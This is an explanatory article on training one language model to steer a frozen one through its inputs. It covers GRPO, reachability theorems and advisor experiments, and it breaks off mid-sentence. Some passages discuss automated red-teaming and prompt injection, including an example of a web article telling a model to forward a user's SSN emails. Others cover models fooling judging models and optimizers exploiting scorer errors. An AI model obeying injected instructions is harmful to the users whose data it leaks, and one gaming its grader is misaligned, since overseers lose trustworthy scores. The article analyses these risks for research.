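# Training one AI model to steer another through its inputs

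## The controller, the frozen model and the training loop

One language model can change what another does by writing text that the second model receives as input. Researchers train the first model until its text reliably produces a particular behaviour in the second, which they leave unchanged. Developers use this method to improve commercial models that they can query but cannot modify, and security teams use it to search for inputs that make a model break its rules.

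Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *ExecTune*, built such a pair at Amazon Web Services. The small model was Qwen3-1.7B, which anyone can download and train, and the stronger one was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which outsiders can use only as a paid service. For each problem in GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic word problems, the small model wrote a short strategy, and Haiku read the problem and the strategy before answering. Haiku solved 70.89% of the test problems on its own and 73.46% with strategies from the small model as downloaded. The team then trained the small model, without changing Haiku, partly on examples of strategies that had worked and partly on a reward for Haiku's success. Haiku's score rose to 93.56%.

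The small model here is the controller, the model that training changes. Haiku is the frozen model, and the strategy is the message.

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The text the model processes at each step is its context, which can include instructions, the question, earlier conversation, documents and the answer so far. A prompt is the part of the context that someone writes to get a particular behaviour. Changing either the weights or the context can change what the model does, but a controller can change only the context.

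Controllers mostly learn by reinforcement learning, which requires a way to grade outputs but, unlike supervised training, no finished examples for the model to reproduce. The model produces several outputs, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and an update makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. For arithmetic, the scorer can be a short program that compares final answers. For looser qualities, such as whether a review suits a ten-year-old reader, researchers often use a judging model, a language model that receives the output and grading instructions and returns a score. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, preferred programs for their own training at OpenAI, on the grounds that a model in training can learn to fool a judging model.

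### One training step

The loop is short. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, describe a version that most later work follows:

1. The trainer draws an input from the training set, say one word problem.
2. The controller writes several different messages about it, commonly eight. They differ because the software samples each token at random from the controller's probabilities.
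3. The frozen model receives the problem with one message at a time and produces an output for each.
4. The scorer grades each output, for instance 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
5. The update adjusts the controller's weights so that messages followed by good scores become more likely and the others less so.

The frozen model is part of the controller's environment. Like a game or simulator in older reinforcement learning, it turns an action into a result, but it is expensive to run. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) ran 50 training steps, each with 32 groups of eight prompts, and tried each of the 12,800 prompts on ten questions. Even at one answer per question, that requires up to 128,000 answers from the frozen model. Asawa's team estimated that a much smaller run of 32,000 calls to a leading commercial model would cost thousands of dollars, so they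 trained against cheaper models in the hope that the advice would transfer.

Step 4 grades only the output, not the message, so the reward is an outcome reward. A message that explains the problem well earns the same score as one that works by some trick if the final answers match. Lingam's team also graded the message itself. Their reward was zero for a strategy in the wrong format, included a judging model's score for whether the strategy was good and left out the final answer, and carried a penalty whenever Haiku did worse with the strategy than without it. The check for leaked answers matters in their setting because a controller rewarded on outcome alone could do very well by solving the problem and passing on the result.

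### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Step 5 needs a standard of comparison. A score of 1 means little if every message would have scored 1. Earlier algorithms trained a second network, often as large as the first, to predict the score that each input should get. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each output with the others in its own group. If the scores of the $G$ messages written for one input have mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, message $i$, with score $R_i$, gets the advantage

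$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma},$$

and the update raises or lowers the probability of every token in that message according to $A_i$.

Suppose a word problem mixes hours and minutes, and the controller writes four notes about it. One recommends converting everything to minutes first, and the frozen model then answers correctly. It answers incorrectly with each of the other three. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The successful note has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each of the others has $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The controller becomes more likely to write notes like the first one and somewhat less likely to write notes like the rest. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and many implementations also penalize the controller for drifting away from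 its original version.

If all four notes succeed, or all four fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the controller learns nothing from that input. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact version of this for right-or-wrong scores. When $k$ of $G$ outputs succeed, the update equals the contrast between the successful and the failed outputs multiplied by $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. With four outputs, this factor is 0.433 for one success, 0.5 for two, and zero for none or four. The chance that all $G$ outputs succeed or all fail is $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the success rate. At a success rate of 5%, this happens in about two-thirds of groups of eight.

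This is a serious problem for controllers because the frozen model gets many questions right or wrong regardless of the controller's message. Before training, Singhal's team tested strong and weak prompts on the training questions and kept only the questions where the strong prompts did better. This removed up to half the data on some benchmarks.

A controller's scores are also noisier than those of a model that answers for itself. The frozen model samples its tokens at random too, so the same note can score 1 on one run and 0 on the next, and the note about minutes may have scored well only by luck. This noise averages out over thousands of groups, but it slows learning. Scoring a prompt on ten questions, as in RLPE, reduces the noise.

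GRPO also has known biases. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to inputs where nearly all outputs get the same reward. The original formula also divides by the length of each output, which penalizes long failures less per token than short ones. It therefore does less than one would like to keep a controller's unsuccessful messages short. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions, so the advantages in the example above would be 0.75 and −0.25.

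### The pair as one system

Seen from outside, controller and frozen model together are one system that takes an input $x$ and returns an output $y$. Lingam's team write its behaviour as a composed policy, where "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{m} \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\, \pi_F(y \mid x, m).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(m \mid x)$ is the probability that the controller, with weights $\theta$, sends message $m$ given input $x$, and $\pi_F(y \mid x, m)$ is the probability that the frozen model produces $y$ given the input and the message. The sum runs over every message the controller could send.

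Suppose a controller can send only two messages, A and B. It sends A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the frozen model answers correctly with probability 0.9 after A and 0.4 after B. The overall probability of a correct answer is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75$. If training raises the share of A to 95%, this probability rises to 0.875. It can never exceed 0.9, because training changes how often the controller sends each message but not how the frozen model responds to it.

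The formula also explains why a controller can learn without any view inside the frozen model. Write $r(m)$ for the average score that follows message $m$. The expected reward is $\sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\, r(m)$, and its derivative with respect to the controller's weights is

$$\sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\, r(m)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid x).$$

The only derivative here is of the controller's own probabilities, which the trainer can compute. The frozen model enters only through $r(m)$, which the trainer can estimate by sending the message and grading the reply, so ordinary paid API access to the model is enough.

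### Methods that do more than change the input

Fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt a model, changes its weights and so changes $\pi_F$ itself. Developers who can fine-tune a model will often do better that way. On one translation task, for example, Asawa's team got better results by training a model directly than by training an advisor for it. But the companies behind the strongest models mostly don't release the weights, and fine-tuning can damage abilities it wasn't meant to change.

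Activation steering changes a model's computation without changing its weights. As the model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations, and an experimenter adds a chosen vector to them. This changes the output even when the context is identical. A method works through inputs alone only if it makes no difference beyond chance between two runs with the same context.

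Proxy-tuning also fails the test, because it changes the large model's token probabilities without adding anything to its context. It measures how fine-tuning changed a small model's score for each possible next token, and adds that change to the large model's scores while the large model writes.

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method. It also starts from a small model in a tuned and an untuned version, but it leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged. The large model writes several candidate continuations, each a chunk of tokens long. The small pair ranks them by how much likelier the tuned version finds each one than the untuned version does, and the large model continues from the best candidates. The method needs only text from the large model, so it works on closed models. It raised the win rate of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct against gpt-4-turbo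 from 16.0% to 20.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following. The small models only choose among texts that the large model wrote by itself. They write nothing for it to read, and this, rather than access to the large model's internals, separates the method from a controller.

Learned continuous prompts, or soft prompts, are a borderline case. A model looks up a vector for each token before processing it. A soft prompt is a series of trained vectors that enter at the same point but don't correspond to words. The weights stay fixed and the influence comes through the input, so the composed policy still describes the result, with vectors in place of text. But people can't type or read such a prompt, a text-only service can't accept it, and training one normally requires derivatives through the frozen model. RLPrompt, an early reinforcement learning method, searches over real tokens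 instead, though its prompts often read as gibberish. Any limit on what soft prompts can achieve also applies to text prompts of the same length, because every text prompt is a special case of a vector prompt of that length.

### Design choices

The composed policy leaves many design choices open, starting with how often the controller writes. In RLPE, a 9-billion-parameter controller sees ten of the frozen model's attempts, each with its mark, and writes one static prompt for every later question, so it doesn't need to run again. In ExecTune, the controller writes a new strategy for each problem, which can respond to the details of that problem but requires an extra model run each time. A static prompt is also easier to oversee, because a person can read and approve it once, whereas thousands of separate messages reach the frozen model unread unless somebody sets up a monitor.

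Some controllers write one message per task, while others keep commenting as the task proceeds. In *AdviSD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues at Google (2026) trained an advisor for an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps by calling software tools. The advisor can comment or abstain before each of the agent's responses. It gets a single reward at the end of the task for all of these choices, so a pointless comment in a successful run gets the same credit as the one that made the run succeed. For harder tasks, Asawa's team had the frozen model make a first attempt and the controller comment on it, which they expected to guard against harmful advice.

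The reward determines whether a controller helps the frozen model or attacks it. A controller that scores 1 when the frozen model solves the problem learns to be an advisor. The same five steps produce an automated red-teamer, a model that searches for failures, if the controller instead scores 1 when the frozen model breaks a rule. GPT-Red is an example of such a red-teamer.

The frozen model may also not stay frozen. Developers will usually want to retrain the target model after a round of attacks, and in self-play both models update against each other, so a message that used to work may stop working. *IH-Challenge* reverses the roles by keeping the attacker's weights fixed and training the target model to resist. The attacker improves each attack by trial and error within a fixed budget. Its attacks still get harder during training because it refines them against a target that keeps getting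 better at resisting them.

Papers have not settled on names for the two roles.

| Work | Controller | Frozen model | What the controller writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingam and colleagues | guide | core | a strategy for each problem |
| Asawa and colleagues | advisor | student | advice for each input, or every few steps |
| Singhal and colleagues | advisor | task model | one static prompt |
| Agrawal and colleagues | advisor | executor | advice, or none, before each response |
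| Guo and colleagues | attacker (weights fixed) | defender (retrained) | an instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one |

### Whose instructions count

Commercial models receive the context as a series of entries, each labeled with its source, rather than as the single stretch of text described so far. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, distinguishes system entries, which OpenAI adds; developer entries, from whoever built the application; user entries; the model's own earlier replies; and tool entries, which contain the output of programs such as web browsers.

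The instruction hierarchy ranks these sources for cases where their instructions conflict: system first, then developer, user and tool. Guo's team give it an exact form. Start with everything the model could answer, and call that collection $\mathcal{B}_0$. Each source's instructions permit only some answers, and $\mathcal{C}_i$ stands for those that the source in place $i$ of the ranking permits. Going down the ranking,

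$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this set is not empty,} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system entry forbids revealing a PIN, the user asks for an answer in French, and a web page contains a request for the PIN. The response can be in French without revealing the PIN, so the user gets an answer in French. The request on the web page conflicts with the system entry, so it has no effect.

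The *Model Spec* gives tool results and quoted text no authority unless someone higher in the ranking grants it. The formula is less strict and would let a model follow an instruction from a tool as long as it didn't conflict with anything ranked higher. This difference matters because a harmful instruction on a web page may not contradict anything the user thought to say.

Prompt injection is text placed in untrusted content to make a model follow instructions that neither its developer nor its user gave. In OpenAI's example, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary, but the article ends with a postscript asking the model to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward the results to a stranger. OpenAI says the model should write the summary, point out the odd request and send nothing unless the user confirms. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026)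 distinguishes prompt injection, in which a tool's text overrides the user, from a jailbreak, in which a user's text overrides the system's safety rules.

A filter that looks for suspicious wording can't fully solve this. As *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out, no text is inherently an instruction or inherently data. The same email can be harmless information in one conversation and an order to leak a project's details in another. Models have to learn the distinction, and they learn it imperfectly. When Guo's team trained GPT-5-Mini to respect the hierarchy, its success rate against human attackers who adapted their attempts rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, which still leaves about one failure in eight.

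A controller's message must have one of these labels. RLPE's prompts fill the system entry and a template around the user's question, and the frozen model is supposed to obey both. The attacker in *IH-Challenge* can write only in a low-ranking entry, where the defender is supposed to ignore anything that conflicts with its higher-ranking instructions. The same sentence can be advice in a place the developer has set aside for it and prompt injection in a web page. The five steps of the training loop are the same in either case.

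## How far a prompt can move a model whose weights are fixed

In control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, the reachable set is the set of outcomes that some input can bring about. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to language models. For a starting text $x$ and a limit of $k$ tokens, the reachable set $R^k(x)$ contains every output that the model produces after some message of at most $k$ tokens.

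This definition assumes that the software always picks the most likely token, so each message leads to exactly one output. If the software samples tokens instead, each message leads to a probability distribution over outputs, and the controller can choose only among those distributions. Their number is finite but enormous, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ ten-token messages.

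### The best-message ceiling

The controller's expected reward is a weighted average of the scores $r(x,m)$ that follow each message $m$ on input $x$, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest item:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid x)\, r(x,m)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_m r(x,m)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is the ceiling. However long training lasts, the controller can't do better than sending the best available message for every input.

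Suppose the controller has three messages for a problem, which lead to a correct answer 30%, 50% and 60% of the time. Choosing among them with equal probability gives a correct answer 46.7% of the time. A perfect controller always sends the third message and gets 60%.

A static prompt has a lower maximum success rate because it uses the same message for every input. If a second, equally common kind of problem is added, on which the same three messages succeed 70%, 40% and 20% of the time, their averages across both kinds are 50%, 45% and 40%. The best static prompt therefore gets 50%, while a controller that chooses a message for each problem can reach 65%.

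The ceiling is higher if messages can contain answers. If the correct answer to the first problem is 42, the frozen model might copy it from the message "the answer is 42" 98% of the time. That would raise the ceiling on this problem from 60% to 98%, although the frozen model is no better at solving it. Nearly every question has a message like this, so the ceiling over all possible messages is close to 100% for any model that copies reliably.

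At that point, the controller's own knowledge is the limit. Suppose it can solve only 40% of such problems itself. If it always passes on its own answer and the frozen model copies it, the pair succeeds about 39% of the time. The controller would do better to send the message that gives a 60% success rate.

A message can elicit an ability that the frozen model has but doesn't reliably use, or it can supply information that the model lacks, such as the meaning of a foreign word or the answer itself. Most useful advice probably does some of both. A rough way to check whether the model already has the ability is to run it many times without help and see if it sometimes succeeds.

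### How much ten tokens can do

Bhargava and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 40 billion weights. They took passages from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, placed in front of a passage, would make a chosen token the most likely continuation. They succeeded more than 97% of the time when the target was the token that came next in the original text, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model already rated most likely. When they drew targets evenly from the whole vocabulary, they succeeded 46% of the time on one of the models, Falcon-7b. Prompts of four tokens or fewer were enough to make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

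These figures are lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. They also cover only a single output token, and forcing one word is much easier than getting a correct ten-line solution. The search used derivatives computed through the model, which a controller working through a paid service doesn't have. *GenCtrl* (2026) extends the approach to whole dialogues and image generators, and applies a stricter standard under which a model is controllable only if users can steer it to the desired outputs from every starting point. It estimates, with statistical error bounds, that current models seldom meet this standard even on simple tasks.

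### What the theorems rule out

The simplest limit comes from counting. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens there are $V^n$ messages of $n$ tokens, so if each message leads to one output, they can produce at most $V^n$ different outputs. There are $V^N$ possible answers of $N$ tokens, so when $N$ is larger than $n$, most of them are out of reach. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, tried all 32,000 one-token prompts on LLaMA-7B and got 24,426 different completions. The limit is sound but loose, because nearly all possible answers are gibberish.

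The transformer, the design behind most language models, sets tighter limits on what a prompt can do. In each layer, an operation called attention passes information to every token from other tokens. For each token, it assigns those other tokens weights that add up to one and computes the weighted average of their vectors.

Bhargava's team proved a limit for a single such layer, assuming a cap on the size of the prompt's vectors. The layer's output at each position is the sum of a part from the prompt and a part from the fixed text. To hit a target exactly, the prompt's part must cancel any component of the text's part that points away from the target. If the size of that component without a prompt is greater than $k\gamma$, no prompt of $k$ tokens can cancel it, where $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the cap. This bound grows in proportion to the prompt's length.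 But a real model stacks dozens of layers with other operations between them, and the theorem doesn't rule out any output for such a model.

Petrov and colleagues studied prefix-tuning, which inserts trained vectors in front of the text at every layer. Its limits, like those of soft prompts, apply to text prompts too. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, and a one-vector prefix takes a share $a_i$ of token $i$'s attention, the new value is

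$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(1 - a_i).$$

If a token gives 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to another, a prefix that takes half of the attention reduces those shares to 30% and 20%, leaving their ratio unchanged. The prefix can only scale down the original output and add a push in a fixed direction, while fine-tuning can rearrange attention freely.

Researchers trained a one-layer transformer to sort digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a prefix achieved 0% on the same task. When the model was instead trained on both orders and two kinds of addition, a prefix could make it perform any one of the four tasks with at least 90% accuracy. In a 40-layer model, a prefix also produced a new combination, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. A prefix achieved only 1% on counting how often each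 digit occurred, which required a skill the model had never learned.

The exact result holds for one layer with fixed inputs. A shift in one layer's output changes the next layer's input, which can change attention there. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes change attention patterns considerably in real language models but still perform badly, so rigid attention may not be the reason they fail. The sorting experiments remain valid either way, but they involve tiny models.

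### Theorems that seem to prove the opposite

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute every computable function, given the right prompt for each. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) has a similar result for smooth functions. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, showed that a one-layer attention network with random weights is enough, so the model doesn't need to be trained.

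The results seem to conflict because they rest on different assumptions. Hsu and Lai's prompts consist of freely chosen vectors, whose values can encode a description of the desired function. The computability proof and the smooth-function proof each use a transformer built for the purpose, as a computer is built to run any program. None of these results establishes that a text prompt can make Claude or GPT-5 do whatever the prompt's writer wants.

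Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt for a transformer with given weights is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method finds the best prompt in every case, so a controller may fall short of what the best prompt could achieve, however well its designers train it.

They also prove that a prompt much shorter than the answer barely changes the average probability per token of a sufficiently long answer. Short prompts can still have large effects by changing how an answer begins. For example, a one-line request for French changes a ten-page reply completely. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the probability of a given answer, token by token. Once the first sentence is in French, the model will mostly continue in French with or without the request.

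At the other extreme, a prompt that is long enough compared with the answer drowns out the question, so the model gives the same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. The theorem gives no general figure for "long enough", but the threshold must often be high, because people routinely ask short questions about long documents and get relevant answers. Prompts whose length grows in proportion to the answer's length can avoid both problems, but only for some transformers.

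### Choosing among tasks the model already knows

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear account of when prompting works. It treats a trained model as an ideal Bayesian predictor that has seen many tasks and uses its context, including the prompt, as evidence about which one it now faces.

Their experiments at Google DeepMind used coin flips. They trained small networks on coins with every possible bias, all equally common. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, an ideal predictor gives the next head a probability of

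$$\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}.$$

A prompt with one head and seven tails prepares the model for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, because the model then gives heads a probability of $2/10$. A prompt with 19 heads and 79 tails gives the same 20% but makes the prediction harder to shift.

Now suppose the coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and both are equally likely. The best predictor starts at 50% and moves quickly towards 20% or 80% as it sees flips. No prompt made of heads and tails produces this behavior. Equal numbers of each give a prediction of 50%, but they are also evidence that the coin is fair. An empty prompt leaves every bias possible. Genewein's team found that trained vectors improved predictions but didn't solve the problem, while changing the weights could solve it.

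Their positive result holds only when the target is a single task that the original training covered. It fails for many mixtures of tasks, and for tasks that require substantially new behavior. Large language models only approximate the ideal predictor, and nobody has a list of the tasks they have learned, so the theory can't predict what a prompt will make GPT-5 do. The theory does fit Petrov's sorting results well.

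### Measured gains and their limits

Asawa and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a controller with ordinary training, using translation into English from Kalamang, a language with very little text for a model to learn from. They scored translations with chrF, which measures how closely the characters match a reference translation. The student, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, scored 31.17 without help, 38.98 with a trained advisor of 3 billion weights, and 42.38 when trained directly with reinforcement learning.

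The advisor achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training, a good result for a method that also works on closed models. But the test used 50 sentences, and both scores were still rising when training stopped, so the final gap could be larger or smaller. The two methods also trained models of different sizes. Kalamang is a favorable case because the student lacks information that an advisor can learn and pass on. GPT-5 already translated Kalamang much better than the student did, and an advisor helped it far less.

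On MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, an advisor with 7 billion weights didn't significantly improve GPT-4o mini's score. Asawa's team think the advisor had nothing to learn that the student didn't already know. That is plausible, but the result could have been the same if better messages existed and training failed to find them. Lingam's team raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score on school arithmetic by more than 20 points, so mathematics as such isn't the obstacle.

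In a Stanford course project, *Learning to Teach for Test-Time Reasoning*, Erdogan and Can tried to find the most that prompts can improve a frozen model. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to make a target. Their frozen model, with half a billion weights, succeeded on 55.4% of attempts. A teacher of the same size, trained by reinforcement learning to write one general prompt, raised this to 58.5%. Hints for each puzzle raised it less, to 57.7%, partly because the teacher made arithmetic mistakes. An evolutionary search over prompts reached 56.9%. Erdogan and Can conclude that prompts can add at most about 3 to 5 percentage points, and that the frozen model sets this limit.

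The success of small teachers and a modest search levelled off, but this is weak evidence for a ceiling on what prompts can achieve. The test had 50 puzzles, so three percentage points are one and a half puzzles, and the reported error margins for the two trained teachers cover only differences between prompts or training checkpoints. A hint could also contain the finished equation, which would surely add more than five points.

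A more informative measurement is the share of puzzles the frozen model solved at least once in 16 attempts, which was 72% without help. The trained teachers raised the model's average success rate but left this share roughly unchanged, as one would expect if their prompts drew out an existing ability rather than adding a new one.

### Is a frozen model a safe model?

Leaving a model's weights unchanged after it passes its safety tests gives some assurance, but no guarantee, that it will stay safe. Removing the controller restores the original behavior, and Asawa's team found that advisors trained for other tasks didn't lower GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MATH-500. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) argues formally that if retraining can produce every behavior that prompts can, the worst case under prompting is no worse than the worst case under retraining.

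But that worst case can still be very bad. A model's behavior depends on both its weights and its context, and safety tests cover only the contexts that the testers tried. It is risky to rely on low probabilities, since in Bhargava's results a few tokens sometimes made the least likely continuation the most likely one. Prompts mainly elicit abilities the model already has, but those abilities can be dangerous. A model that has learned to write malware and also learned to refuse still has the ability, which a prompt could elicit.

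Small changes in behavior can still be harmful. Wahi gives a numerical example with five possible outputs and a scorer that overrates the most common one. Optimizing within a narrow family of distributions, which stands in for prompting, raises the score from 0.75 to 0.87 while true quality falls from 0.31 to 0.04. The bad output was common from the start, so the optimizer needed only a small change to exploit the scorer's error.

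*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding vectors to a model's activations almost always creates internal states that no prompt can produce. If researchers trigger a failure this way, an attacker may therefore not be able to trigger it with text. But the proof doesn't rule out such an attack, because a prompt might produce a nearby state, or a different state with the same harmful output.

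The system can change even when the larger model's weights are fixed. If a developer retrains the controller every week, users deal with a different system every week, and the developer has to test the pair again each time.

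## Helpful advice: a small model improves a larger one

A weaker model can help a stronger one at a task because the two fail on different problems. On KodCode, a set of programming exercises, Qwen3-1.7B alone solves 47.47% of the test problems and Claude 3 Haiku alone solves 68.69%. If they failed independently, at least one would solve $1 - 0.5253 \times 0.3131$, or about 84%, of the problems. Hard problems tend to be hard for both, so the true share is probably lower, but still higher than Haiku's score alone. Lingam and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to advise Haiku, and the pair solved 84.00%.

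The small model may also have learned something that the larger one doesn't know. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) gives the example of a financial research agent that has to report a company's quarterly revenue by product category, when the company publishes only each category's share of sales. The agent may fill a table with its own estimates. A better answer would give the percentages and explain that the company doesn't disclose dollar figures. The agent has the skills to write this answer, but it doesn't know that it should answer this way.

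To collect these details, Koyluoglu ran the agent on questions with known answers, had a strong model describe each failure, and tried several strategies on every question to see which worked best. An advisor with 8 billion weights then learned to write the advice that would have helped, from the question alone. It learned from finished examples rather than by reinforcement learning. The agent, which belongs to the company Samaya, already led the leaderboard of FrontierFinance, a public benchmark of 220 questions by financial experts. With the advisor, its score rose from 52.9% to 56.6%, slightly above the 56.0% it scored on its high-effort setting, and each question cost 37% less than on that setting. The advisor didn't have to be a better analyst than the agent, as long as it had learned where this agent tends to go wrong.

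### Advice from untrained models

Small models not trained to give advice often make the larger model perform worse. Asawa and colleagues tested this on RuleArena Taxes, where a model must calculate the tax owed or the refund from a taxpayer's details and the filing instructions. GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right alone and 52.0% right with an untrained advisor. In a software task, Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved 61.2% of issues alone and 52.6% with an untrained advisor.

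The effect is smaller with newer models. Agrawal and colleagues had an untrained Qwen3-8B advise Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on BFCL-v3, a test of software tool use. Gemini's score fell from 57.8% to 56.1% and Claude's from 54.9% to 54.2%. These drops are close to the variation between repeated runs. When each model received advice from a copy of itself, the scores rose to 59.2% and 60.4%, so receiving advice isn't inherently harmful.

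*Allspark* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that making a small model better at mathematics can make it less helpful to a larger one. In its system, two models take turns extending the same chain of reasoning, and the larger one gives the final answer. Qwen3-4B solved 96.9% of a set of competition problems alone and 93.0% when it took turns with an untrained Qwen3-1.7B. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the small model's own score from 81.3% to 89.8%. When Qwen3-4B took turns with the trained model, its score fell further, to 89.8%, the same as the small model's score alone. This would happen if the larger model were deferring to the smaller one, though equal scores don't prove that it was.

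Liang's team trained another copy of the small model to improve the pair's results rather than its own. With this partner, Qwen3-4B scored 96.1% in mathematics, and its score in logical reasoning rose from 81.2% to 82.8%. Each test had 128 questions, so it got one fewer right in mathematics and two more in logical reasoning. The team had also used these questions to choose the best version of the small model. The training removed the harm, but these results are very weak evidence that the small model helps.

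Advice from an untrained advisor did help in Lingam's experiments, by 2.6 to 6.1 percentage points, possibly because the instructions allowed Haiku to use its own approach if that seemed better.

### Rewarding improvement over the unaided model

Ge, Li and Huang (2025), in *WST*, short for Weak-to-Strong Transfer, put the comparison with the unaided model into the reward. A small teacher reads a question $x$ and writes instructions $m$, and a larger student answers the question $K$ times with these instructions. If $g(y_k)$ is the score of answer $k$, the teacher's reward is

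$$r(x,m) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g(y_k) - s(x),$$

where $s(x)$ is the student's average score over ten answers without instructions. If the student solves a problem four times in ten alone and seven times in ten with the instructions, the reward is 0.3. If it succeeds only twice with them, the reward is −0.2.

Averaging the score over several answers makes the reward less noisy. Ge and colleagues used ten answers in mathematics. For a student that succeeds half the time, this reduces the standard deviation of the score from 0.5 with one answer to about 0.16.

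Subtracting $s(x)$ makes the reward easy to interpret but has no effect on training with standard GRPO. All messages in a group concern the same question, so the subtraction lowers every score and the group's mean by the same amount, which leaves the advantages unchanged. Suppose the student succeeds half the time alone, and four messages lead to success rates of 10%, 20%, 20% and 30%. All four messages lower the student's success rate, but the update still makes the fourth more likely. To avoid harm in such a case, a controller needs the option of sending no message. The advisors that Agrawal's team trained have this option, and in Koyluoglu's training examples, the advice is to use no special strategy whenever none beat the agent's default.

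Ge's team used a teacher with 1.5 billion weights for mathematics and one with 0.5 billion for alignment. The main students had 7 billion weights. In the alignment task, two reward models scored the student's replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. The team reported relative improvements of 98% on MATH-500, 45% on GSM8K and 134% on HH-RLHF, the alignment dataset.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify their baselines. The baseline could be, for example, the student with an ordinary prompt, the student with an untrained teacher, or the student with instructions from GPT-4o mini or a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a 98% improvement is possible only from a baseline of about 50% or less, and a 45% improvement only from 69% or less. The 134% figure is even harder to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural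 zero. A rise from 0.5 to 1.17 is an improvement of 134%, but adding 10 to both scores would make the same rise an improvement of 6%.

Trained teachers beat every baseline in every comparison except one, GSM8K with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the student. That student specializes in mathematics, and GSM8K is the easier of the two mathematics tests, so there was probably little room for improvement. Instructions from GPT-4o mini, which had not been trained to give advice, made results slightly worse on GSM8K and HH-RLHF.

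### Advice before, after and during the work

Asawa's team use the name Advisor Models for both their advisors and the systems around them. They tried three arrangements. In one, the two-step design, the advisor reads the input and writes advice, and then the student answers. They used this design to translate from Kalamang and to learn people's preferences.

In the three-step design, the student makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the student revises it. This makes the advisor's job closer to checking than to solving, and in the tax task the advisor learned better this way. The design needs two student answers for every question, though in training the first attempts can be generated once and reused. Bad advice could still hurt the student, as the fall from 64.8% to 52.0% happened with this design.

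With a trained advisor, GPT-4.1 mini got 76.8% of the tax returns right, 12 points more than it did alone. The same advisor raised GPT-5 from 31.2% to 53.6%. Asawa and colleagues have no explanation for why GPT-5 did so much worse than GPT-4.1 mini. The advisor probably does help, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the test set contained only 25 returns. GPT-4.1 mini's gain is equivalent to three more returns correct, and GPT-5's to between five and six. The percentages are all multiples of 0.8, which fits five runs over the same 25 returns, but repeated runs don't make up for a small test set.

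In the multi-turn design, the advisor comments at the start and again as the work proceeds. Asawa's team used it for an agent that fixes issues in Tenacity, a Python library, with new advice after every five actions. The reward was 0 for an unresolved issue and otherwise

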